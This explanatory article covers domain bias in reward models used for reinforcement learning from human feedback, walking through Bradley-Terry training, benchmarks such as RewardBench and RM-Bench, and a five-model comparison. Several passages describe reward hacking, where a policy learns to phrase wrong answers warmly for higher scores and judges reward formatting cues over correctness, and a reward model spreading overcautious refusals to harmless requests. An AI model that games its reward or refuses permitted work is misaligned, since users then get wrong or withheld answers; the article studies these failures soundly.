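# Domain-specific bias in reward models and methods for reducing it

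## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to be biased by domain?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates how good one or more responses to a prompt are. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and reward, then adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher ratings. A domain is a kind of task with its own standard of a good answer, such as mathematics, code, chat, safety or creative writing. A reward model has a domain bias when the quality of its judgements, or the cues behind them, differ systematically between domains.

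Reward models exist because most useful tasks, unlike board games, have no built-in score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good email, for example. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to learn what the user wants, then using reinforcement learning to work out how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce one. A reward model also spares the user from rating every attempt, which would be impractical because reinforcement learning needs so many.

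### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The usual procedure starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

1. Collect preference pairs. Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" and two responses sampled from the model. Response A reads "No, 91 is 7 times 13." Response B reads "Great question! Yes, 91 is prime, because neither 2, 3 nor 5 divides it." A human labeller picks A. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make one preference pair.
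2. Train the reward model. Developers usually take a language model and fit it with a small output layer that produces a single number. They then adjust its weights until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
3. Train the policy. The policy writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If answers that factorise 91 score best, later versions of the policy will factorise more often.

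In the third step, nobody reads the responses, and the reward model's score is the only feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which this score comes once, at the end of each response.

Much later work followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. One ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

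The standard training model for the second step is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82 percent chance that a labeller prefers A. Equal scores would give 50 percent.

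Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs. For the pair about 91, that loss is 0.20. If the two scores had been swapped, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would have strongly pushed the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's.

Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same 82 percent.

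A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs not seen in training for which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gives 50 percent. Perfect accuracy is often impossible because people disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted them with about 72 percent accuracy. An accuracy of 72 percent may therefore be close to the maximum when the choice is a matter of taste, and poor when each question has one right answer.

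### What a reward model outputs

The model in the example outputs only a number, which makes it a scalar reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two designs that also produce text. A semi-scalar reward model writes a critique of the response and then outputs a number, typically from a separate output layer. A generative reward model writes its whole judgement as text, and a simple program extracts the score or verdict from that text.

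Cutting across these designs is the question of what gets scored. Pointwise judging gives each response its own score. Pairwise judging names the better of two. Liu and colleagues point to existing methods for all six combinations. For the two answers about 91, the outputs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A: 2.0; B: 0.5 | +1.5, where a positive number means that A is better |
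| Semi-scalar | "The factorisation is correct": 2.0. "91 is not prime": 0.5 | A short comparison, then 0.93 as the probability of the verdict "A" |
| Generative | "A gives a correct factorisation. B is wrong, since 7 divides 91. A: 9 out of 10. B: 2 out of 10." | "B misses the divisor 7. A is better." |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but it then scores each response by itself. This is convenient for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N, the practice of sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. A pairwise judge cannot rate a single response, and it needs an extra procedure to compare more than two.

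A scalar reward model returns the same number each time it scores the same response, while a generative one can write a different critique on each run, so a developer can sample several judgements and add up the scores. Generative models are slower because writing a paragraph takes far longer than computing one number, and Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own model. They also note a weakness of pairwise comparison, which usually requires choosing one response as better even when both are equally good.

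The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts reward models in much the same way, so these terms are reasonably settled, but "domain bias" doesn't yet have a settled meaning.

### Four things that "domain bias" can mean

In the literature, domain bias usually means uneven accuracy across domains, probably in part because accuracy is the easiest thing to measure. For example, a reward model might rank 95 of 100 pairs of maths answers correctly but only 60 of 100 pairs of safety answers. Liu and colleagues called it a domain bias when scalar and semi-scalar reward models beat generative ones on test sets where answers were verifiably right or wrong, but fell behind on other sets.

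Domain bias can also mean relying on a cue that is right in one domain and wrong in another. Lambert gives the example of a blunt reply and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Warmth is arguably part of a good answer there. Response B about the number 91 is also the warmer of its pair, but it is false. A reward model that has learned to score warmer replies higher will do well on the presentation example and badly on the arithmetic.

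Scores can also be incomparable across domains. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to every maths prompt would not change any probability in the training data. The training objective therefore does not fix the zero point for maths relative to the zero point for poetry. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a constant so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but a single constant cannot align one domain with another. Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 5 as training material. If maths answers score from 8 to 12 and poems from −2 to 2, the developer will keep even the worst maths answers and discard even the best poems.

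Domains can differ in the size of the gaps between scores as well as in their zero point. Under the formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If labellers pick the better maths answer 95 percent of the time, the best-fitting difference is about 2.9. If they pick the better poem 60 percent of the time, it is about 0.4. A policy that earns reward in both domains therefore gains roughly seven times as much from improving its maths answer as from improving its poem, even though nobody chose to give maths more weight.

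Finally, a preference learned in one domain can spread to others. Suppose the safety data contain many requests for dangerous help, and labellers rightly chose the cautious reply each time. The reward model may then score caution highly everywhere, including on a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, where the best reply is the command. This overlaps with the case of the warm reply, and the same reward model could have both problems. To investigate the warmth problem, one would check whether a cue remains valid from one task to the next, whereas for caution one would check how programming scores change when someone adds or removes the safety data. The preference for caution may be entirely correct in the safety domain, and some spreading is useful, since a reward model that carried nothing over between domains would need fresh data for every kind of task.

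These four problems do not all show up in the same tests. Bad scales do not affect accuracy, because a reward model can order every pair correctly in every domain and still score poems ten points lower than sums. A misleading cue lowers accuracy only if the test includes pairs in which the cue points to the worse answer. If the correct answers in a maths test happen to be warm, a reward model that relies on warmth will pass.

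Domain bias is different from social bias, which is what "bias" means in most public discussion of AI. Social bias is about how a system treats groups of people, for instance whether it assumes that a nurse is a woman. Ouyang and colleagues measured it separately, using two datasets designed to test for it, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. They found that InstructGPT did not significantly improve on GPT-3, the model it started from. A reward model can have either kind of bias without the other. For example, it could be equally accurate in every domain and still favour answers that repeat a stereotype.

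### Why a weak domain matters

Uneven accuracy matters because a single reward model often scores many kinds of task, rather than a separate model scoring each. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, for example, scored responses to prompts that were about 46 percent open-ended generation, 12 percent open question answering, 8 percent chat and 4 percent summarisation, with the rest spread over brainstorming, rewriting, classification and other uses.

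The policy receives the score without any indication of how reliable it is. If the reward model's mistakes in a domain were random, they would partly cancel out and the policy would learn little there, but mistakes that follow a cue do not cancel. A reward model that scores the warm answer about 91 higher will do the same for 87 and 119 (neither is prime), and reinforcement learning will steadily train the policy to give its wrong arithmetic more warmly. Lambert describes the learned reward as at best a proxy for what people want and regards this kind of over-optimisation as a persistent danger of the method.

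Developers can restrain the policy by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. InstructGPT's objective uses one coefficient to set the strength of this penalty for every prompt, whatever the domain. Raising the coefficient to limit the damage in domains where the reward model is weak therefore also gives up some of the improvement in domains where it is strong.

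Another option is to bypass the reward model on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose answers a rule can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program with tests. This has become a standard part of training. The reward model then scores the remaining tasks, such as essays, advice and conversation. Wrong scores are harder to catch on these tasks because, as Liu and colleagues observe, the criteria are more varied and there is often no reference answer.

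Experiments are needed to measure how much harm this does, and it may be less than the mechanism suggests. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data, so good behavior can transfer to domains where a policy got little direct feedback. However, Bai and colleagues gathered almost all their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, and they suspected that reinforcement learning on smaller models might be harder simply because those models' answers look different from anything in the reward model's training data. In that case the kinds of task stayed the same and only the model writing the answers changed, whereas moving from chat to code also changes what counts as a good answer.

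## How is domain bias measured, and how large is it?

Researchers usually measure domain bias by comparing a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs from several domains. Test sets differ a great deal in how the better response in each pair is determined. They also divide tasks into domains differently, so a reward model can appear similarly accurate across domains on one test set but not on another.

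### The main test sets

The first was RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and others released in 2024. Its 2,985 prompts each come with two responses and fall into four domains: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning includes pairs of correct and buggy programs, and Safety mixes requests that a language model should refuse with ones it should answer.

Other teams built successors within months. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which tests human preference in one half and correctness in the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a response's style affects how well a reward model judges its content. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios, while *JudgeBench* (2024) focuses on pairs in which one response is objectively wrong. Reward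 models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy that guessing would achieve.

| Test set | Domains | What decides the better response | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning | Labels from existing datasets, checked by hand | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety, Focus, Ties | Depends on the domain: programs, agreement between language models, rubrics, manual checks | 25% (Ties has its own score) |
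| RM-Bench | Chat, Code, Math, Safety | Deliberate errors, unit tests, known answers, refusals | 50% |
| PPE Preference | Open conversation, with subsets such as maths prompts | Votes by users | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro), maths (MATH), science (GPQA), code (MBPP-Plus), instruction following (IFEval) | Automatic checks | 50% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Language models acting as judges | 50% for pairs, lower for best-of-N |
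| JudgeBench | Knowledge, reasoning, maths, code | Objective correctness | 50% |

PPE's 16,038 human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. These votes depend partly on taste, so the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is lower on them than on automatically checked answers.

For the correctness half, Frick and colleagues had four language models write 32 responses to each prompt. They dropped prompts that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, then drew five pairs for each remaining prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Both responses in a pair come from the same language model, so the reward model cannot succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. The mistakes were not inserted deliberately, so they also look the way they would in real training.

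About 70 percent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are questions that real users asked a chatbot and that had not appeared in earlier tests. Each prompt has four responses, one of them correct, except in the Ties domain, which contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Ties is therefore one of the few tests that measure the size of score differences as well as their order.

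### How RM-Bench separates style from content

Liu, Yao and colleagues give an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment is about superposition, and it scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct explanation.

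RM-Bench tests for this systematically. For each of its 1,327 prompts, it has a chosen and a rejected response, and each of these exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and the like). Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

- Easy: the chosen response has the more elaborate style.
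- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only by style, always preferring the fancier response, would score 100 percent on Easy, 50 percent on Normal (where it would have to guess) and 0 percent on Hard. Its average would be 50 percent, the same as random guessing. The average is therefore a poor measure of what a reward model relies on. The gap between Easy and Hard is much more informative because the content is the same in both. Calculating that gap for each domain shows where a reward model relies most on style.

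In 2024, Skywork-Reward, then one of the strongest reward models, averaged about 70 percent accuracy on RM-Bench. When style favoured the wrong response, its accuracy fell to 46.6 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The Safety domain contains two kinds of prompts that call for opposite responses. In 284 prompts the request is harmful and the right response is a refusal, while in 157 the request only sounds alarming ("How to kill an enemy in Video Game?") and the right response is an answer. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward modelling, treats the two kinds as separate domains. This separation is useful because a reward model that always preferred refusals would get 64 percent of the pooled prompts right, which looks like mediocre judgement about safety even though the model has none.

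### How uneven are published reward models?

Results on JudgeBench suggest that objective errors can be hard to spot. The benchmark has 350 pairs of responses, and judges that compare two responses see each pair in both orders, so favoring the first one does not help. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reward models scored between 59 and 64 percent, and even GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, often did only slightly better than guessing.

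RewardBench 2 shows differences between domains more clearly. In Malik and colleagues' results, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on judging whether a response addresses the question (Focus), but only 66.3 on judging whether a response obeys constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" (Precise Instruction Following).

Some of that 32-point difference reflects how hard Precise Instruction Following is for all models, since no other leading model reached 66.3. Comparing two models across the same domains controls for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge, beat the Skywork model by 12 points on Math but trailed it by 18 on Focus. Both models faced the same questions, so a difference in difficulty between the two domains can't explain the reversal.

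However, Gemini and Skywork also differ in size, training data and almost everything else. Testing whether the type of reward model matters requires holding those other factors constant.

### Five reward models on one base

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek came closest to doing this in April 2025. They trained five reward models from Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google with 27 billion parameters:

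- DeepSeek-BTRM, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (scalar, pointwise).
- DeepSeek-PairRM, which outputs one number for a pair (scalar, pairwise).
- CLoud, which writes a critique and then outputs a number (semi-scalar, pointwise).
- LLM-as-a-Judge, which writes a comparison and names the winner (generative, pairwise).
- DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles and critiques before scoring (generative, pointwise).

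The preference data were as similar as the designs allow, but the training was not identical. The two generative models also learned from judgements written by DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger language model, after the researchers removed the incorrect ones. CLoud learned from critiques written by DeepSeek-V2.5, which were not filtered this way because a critique alone contains no score to check.

These are the results with one judgement per item, in percent. The last row is a calculation from the other five.

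| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| Mean of the five | 84.0 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that their method gives "significantly less biases compared to scalar and semi-scalar RMs" (reward models). They based this on the fact that those models led on PPE Correctness but each fell behind on some other test set. They added that most public scalar reward models also perform unevenly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scores 94.1 on RewardBench but 56.6 on each half of PPE.

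The paper does not define a numerical measure of bias, and the conclusion depends heavily on which measure a reader picks. Three candidates can be calculated from the paper's tables.

| | Raw range | Range after subtracting the means | Worst subset with a 50% chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 23.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 (RMB harmlessness pairs) |
| PairRM | 28.9 | 7.5 | 52.3 (RewardBench Safety) |
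| CLoud | 19.6 | 3.1 | 53.5 (GPQA science pairs) |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 24.6 | 5.8 | 50.2 (MBPP-Plus code pairs) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 26.2 | 9.0 | 50.1 (MBPP-Plus code pairs) |

The raw range, a model's highest score minus its lowest, is a poor measure of domain bias because RewardBench is easier than the other benchmarks, and all five models score highest on it.

Subtracting each test set's mean removes the difference in difficulty between test sets. The Bradley-Terry model is 2.3 points below the mean on RewardBench, 2.3 above on PPE Preference, 4.2 above on PPE Correctness and 4.8 below on RMB, a range of 9.0 points. DeepSeek-GRM also has a range of 9.0, from 2.7 below on PPE Correctness to 6.3 above on RMB. On this measure the two are equally uneven, and CLoud is by far the most even.

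The results are similar on each model's worst subset, where accuracy is close to chance. The Bradley-Terry model does worst at picking the less harmful of two responses, and DeepSeek-GRM at picking the program that works.

There is something to be said for the DeepSeek team's reading, though. A range counts it against a model if it is unusually good somewhere, and most of DeepSeek-GRM's 9.0 comes from its strong result on RMB. If bias means falling well behind the alternatives in some domain, the relevant figure is the largest shortfall below the mean. That is 2.7 points for DeepSeek-GRM, against 4.8 for Bradley-Terry and 4.5 for PairRM. CLoud still does better, at 2.0. So the claim holds against the two scalar models on this fourth measure, and against the semi-scalar model on none of the four. (CLoud's evenness isn't worth much by itself, of course. A coin is perfectly even. Its average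 over the four test sets was 68.7, against 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM.)

Results within each test set are more informative than any of these summary figures. On RMB, the Bradley-Terry model beat DeepSeek-GRM on helpfulness pairs, 83.0 to 80.5, but lost on harmlessness pairs, 51.0 to 76.1. On PPE Correctness, the Bradley-Terry model led in all five domains, by 1.2 points on science, 4.0 on general knowledge, 4.4 on maths, 6.2 on instruction following and 18.7 on code. Code accounts for more than half of DeepSeek-GRM's deficit on verifiable tasks.

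When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer as a reference, its accuracy on the code pairs rose from 50.1 to 86.6 percent. The model therefore seems to struggle with working out which program is right rather than with comparing programs.

### Errors in the RewardBench breakdown

The paper's detailed table for RewardBench contains at least two mistakes. A model's RewardBench total is the plain average of its four domain scores, which makes the table easy to check:

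| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of the four | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 96.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| PairRM | 95.5 | 86.8 | 52.3 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| CLoud | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.4 |

The Bradley-Terry domain scores average to PairRM's total, and PairRM's average to Bradley-Terry's, so either the totals or the domain scores are swapped. CLoud's four scores are identical to those of LLM-as-a-Judge and do not average to its own total, which looks like a copying error. It is unclear whether a later version of the paper corrects the table.

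If the totals for the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM are swapped, the headline result changes, because the Bradley-Terry model then scores 87.1 on RewardBench and its average over the four test sets rises from 68.6 to 70.0, just above DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9. Its raw range would grow to 29.2, but its range after subtracting the means would stay at 9.0. If the domain scores are swapped instead, the totals are correct, the Safety score of 52.3 belongs to the Bradley-Terry model, and PairRM's worst subset becomes GPQA, at 55.0.

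CLoud probably has a serious weakness in Safety that its copied row doesn't show. A second row for CLoud in the same table, with scores averaged over eight sampled critiques, lists a Safety score of 56.2. However the mistakes are corrected, the three models that output a number have Safety scores of roughly 52, 56 and 76, compared with 83.5 and 88.0 for the two generative models. This gap supports the DeepSeek team's broader point better than their summary does, since it agrees with the harmlessness results on RMB, a test set with different prompts and labels.

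### What can fake or hide a domain gap

A reward model can score well in a domain without judging what the domain is supposed to test. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution typically puts its final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command, while the wrong solution puts it under a heading that reads "# Answer". A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to answers in \boxed{} can pass without checking the mathematics. Its maths score will then look excellent next to its score for code or chat, but the gap will be an artefact of formatting. Frick and colleagues object more generally that many test sets use manufactured rejected responses, which influences what the errors look like.

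PPE avoids manufactured errors, but a response's length can still hint at whether it is correct. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer response. It scored between 48 and 52 percent, close to chance, on general knowledge, maths, science and instruction following, but only 31 percent on code. Apparently the longer program was usually the incorrect one, so a rule that always picked the shorter program would score about 69 percent.

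That is almost exactly the Bradley-Terry model's 68.8 on the same test. Nobody has shown that the model uses length in this way, and it may well have learned something real about code. But a rule with no knowledge of programming could produce the largest gap in the five-model comparison. Comparing the models on pairs of programs of equal length would be an easy way to check whether length explains the gap.

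Labels can also favour one type of reward model. Malik and colleagues note that RMB uses language models to decide which response is better. A generative reward model trained on another language model's judgements might agree with such labels partly because the two models have similar biases. This could explain some of the 25-point gap on harmlessness pairs, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, especially since results on RewardBench's hand-checked Safety labels point the same way.

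Overlap between training and test data is another problem. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, and PPE Correctness draws on public benchmarks that developers have used for years. If a training set contains many prompts that resemble the test in one domain and few in another, scores will differ across domains more because of the data than because of the reward model. Malik and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. Across the many reward models they trained themselves, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, which they interpreted as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

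Averages can hide gaps, as the pooled Safety score in RM-Bench does. They can also combine scores with different chance levels. RMB's total is the average of four scores, two from ordinary pairs and two from best-of-N items, where the model must pick the best of three or more responses. Guessing gets 50 percent on the pairs and at most 33 percent on the best-of-N items. The Bradley-Terry model's 57.9 on RMB is therefore further above chance than DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8 on PPE Correctness, where guessing gets 50 percent throughout.

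One way to put such scores on a common footing is to calculate the share of the distance from chance to perfection:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

The Skywork model scores 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following, which has four options per question. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that is 0.55, equivalent to a score of 77.5 on ordinary pairs.

The way researchers handle ties can also shift scores. DeepSeek-GRM rates each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, so ties are common, whereas scalar reward models output decimals that almost never tie. Liu and colleagues broke ties at random by shuffling the responses and taking the first one with the top score. In domains where the judge can't distinguish between responses, this pushes its accuracy towards 50 percent. A scalar model with a weak but useful preference would gain some accuracy from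 it.

Lastly, the DeepSeek tables have no error bars, and neither do most others. A rough 95 percent interval is easy to calculate. For an accuracy p (as a fraction) on n independent items, it extends this far on each side:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95 percent margin of error is less than a point on PPE Preference, which has roughly 16,000 votes. It is about 7 points for the Skywork model on Precise Instruction Following, which has 160 prompts. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, it is about 5 points, so most of the difference between a reward model that scores 59 percent and one that scores 64 percent could be due to chance.

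By the same formula, the uncertainty on PPE's code pairs is at most about 4 points, since there are a little over 500 prompts. An 18.7-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, whatever causes it. DeepSeek-GRM's score of 50.1 can't be distinguished from guessing or from LLM-as-a-Judge's 50.2.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

Fixed test sets become less useful over time because developers can train towards them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing new test items for each set of reward models being compared. Response pairs on which two reward models agree cannot show which model is better, so the method focuses on the pairs where they disagree most.

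Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, with a language model rewriting them to make them harder and less familiar. Collect five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.
2. Let every reward model score every response, and rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each two reward models A and B, find the ten pairs of responses with the largest discrepancy, |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|.
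4. Ask a judge which response is better in each of those pairs, and turn the wins and losses into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, this time with reward models as the competitors.

Suppose reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2, while reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.8. The discrepancy between their score gaps is |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2, so the pair is likely to be selected for judging. Ten reward models form 45 match-ups and yield 450 selected pairs, instead of the 10,000 comparisons needed to judge everything. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the pairs, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 percent of the time.

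The ranking differed from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads Malik and colleagues' table, came last of ten and agreed with the judge on 24.9 percent of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model from the same family, came first with 91.6 percent, although its average on PPE Correctness is only about 56. Luo and colleagues infer that fixed test sets may overestimate how well some reward models perform on unfamiliar material.

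That may be right, but a figure of 24.9 percent is less bad than it sounds. When two reward models disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong, so the agreement rates of all the models average about 50 percent (49.9 in this case). A low rate means that a model is usually the wrong one when it disagrees with these particular models, not that it would do worse than chance on ordinary pairs.

The judge also applied the same seven criteria to every prompt, including accuracy, conciseness, depth and practicality. In one published example, both answers debunk the myth that lemmings jump off cliffs en masse, and the Skywork model loses because it scores the shorter one higher. Reasonable people could prefer either answer. Using the same criteria for every prompt is a limitation in a study of domain bias, because a reward model with the right standards for each domain could lose to one whose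 scores match the judge's general preferences.

The method produces a single ranking rather than a score for each domain. Researchers could run a separate competition for each domain, such as code or safety, though Luo and colleagues concede that their prompts cover highly specialised fields poorly. They also trained a reward model on 4,500 of the contested pairs, and the results show why separate scores are useful. The model gained 4.5 points on RewardBench 2's Math domain and 7.1 on Ties, but lost 5.4 on Focus and 1.6 on Safety. They report an overall gain of 3.1 points, but the six domain scores in their table average to a gain of only 1.2.

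### What a sound test needs

A domain gap can be attributed to the type of reward model only if every type is tested with the same base model and preference data, because both have large effects of their own. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from a single base, Tulu 8B SFT, on two different preference datasets. With the Tulu dataset, the best model scored 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus. With the Skywork dataset, the best scored 62.9 and 93.7, so changing the data moved Focus by more than 20 points. The base model also matters. In Math, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outscored others ten times their size that were built on Llama or Tulu.

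The test should also include domains that are missing from the training data. A reward model that does badly on code may just need more data if it saw no code in training, but if it saw plenty, it has a deeper problem than missing data. PPE suits this test because anyone can add a domain by sampling responses to a benchmark that has automatic checks. Using fresh prompts also reduces the risk of overlap with training data.

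Scores should be reported separately for each domain, with confidence intervals. The intervals should be calculated over prompts rather than pairs, because RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt share the same content and are not independent. When two reward models are scored on the same items, an interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than one for each score.

The most important single number is probably the score in the worst domain, measured against chance, because reinforcement learning will use the reward model there too. With many small subsets, one will score low by bad luck, and the minimum will make every reward model look worse than it is. Researchers can limit this by fixing a short list of domains in advance and collecting enough pairs for each. With 2,000 independent pairs per domain, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 2 points on either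 side of an accuracy near 50 percent, which is narrow enough to distinguish a weak reward model from one that is guessing.

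## Why does preference training produce it?

Domain bias has at least six plausible causes, and the evidence for them varies a lot. A short proof shows that the Bradley-Terry loss gives scores no common zero point. Experiments have shown that some reward models rely on wording instead of meaning, and that preferences can spread from one domain to others. The evidence is weaker for conflicting cues and conflicting objectives, and mixed for missing knowledge.

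### No common zero point

Take a reward model r and add to each score an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt x. The amount can be different for every prompt. For any preference pair, the new difference between the scores is

[r(x, chosen) + b(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + b(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry loss for two responses to the same prompt is −log σ of the preferred response's reward minus the other's, so adding the same constant b to both rewards doesn't change the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses, so asking labellers to rank nine answers instead of comparing two doesn't determine b either.

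Here are two invented reward models that differ only by an offset of −6 on one of two prompts:

| Prompt | Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is 91 a prime number?" | Correct | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Is 91 a prime number?" | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Write a haiku about rain" | Better | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| "Write a haiku about rain" | Worse | 0.6 | −5.4 |

Both models predict that labellers will prefer the correct answer 82 percent of the time and the better haiku 60 percent of the time. Both have a total loss of 0.71, so nothing in the preference pairs favours one model over the other. Yet in the first model the better haiku scores above the wrong answer to the question about 91, while in the second it scores 5.5 points below that answer.

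*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so its difference is always zero and the data don't constrain its weight. A trained model's offsets come from its starting weights and from whatever it learned about responses.

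Differences in reward scores between prompts can be large. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained scalar reward models on chat preferences and measured the average gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, in units of the standard deviation of all scores on that test set. If scores followed a normal distribution and did not depend on the prompt, the average gap would be about 1.13. It was 1.09 on a set of maths pairs but only 0.41 on a set of code pairs, so the scores for code depended heavily on the prompt. The gap for code is small partly because a correct program and a buggy version of it look alike. These results also concern offsets between prompts within one domain, not between domains.

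An offset does less harm in reinforcement learning than one might expect. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that it leaves the best policy unchanged when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of response y. Adding b(x) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

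Domain-specific bias becomes a problem when a developer compares scores across prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives two such uses, routing prompts between models and blocking unsafe responses, and recommends an extra calibration step for both. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a third, in which researchers picked low-scoring prompts for further training. Because score distributions differed between task domains, they normalised the scores within each domain before choosing. Those scores rated each answer against a reference answer, so some of the difference may have come from the policy doing better in some domains rather than from bias.

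Offsets don't affect accuracy, so a reward model that picks the less harmful response only half the time must have some other problem.

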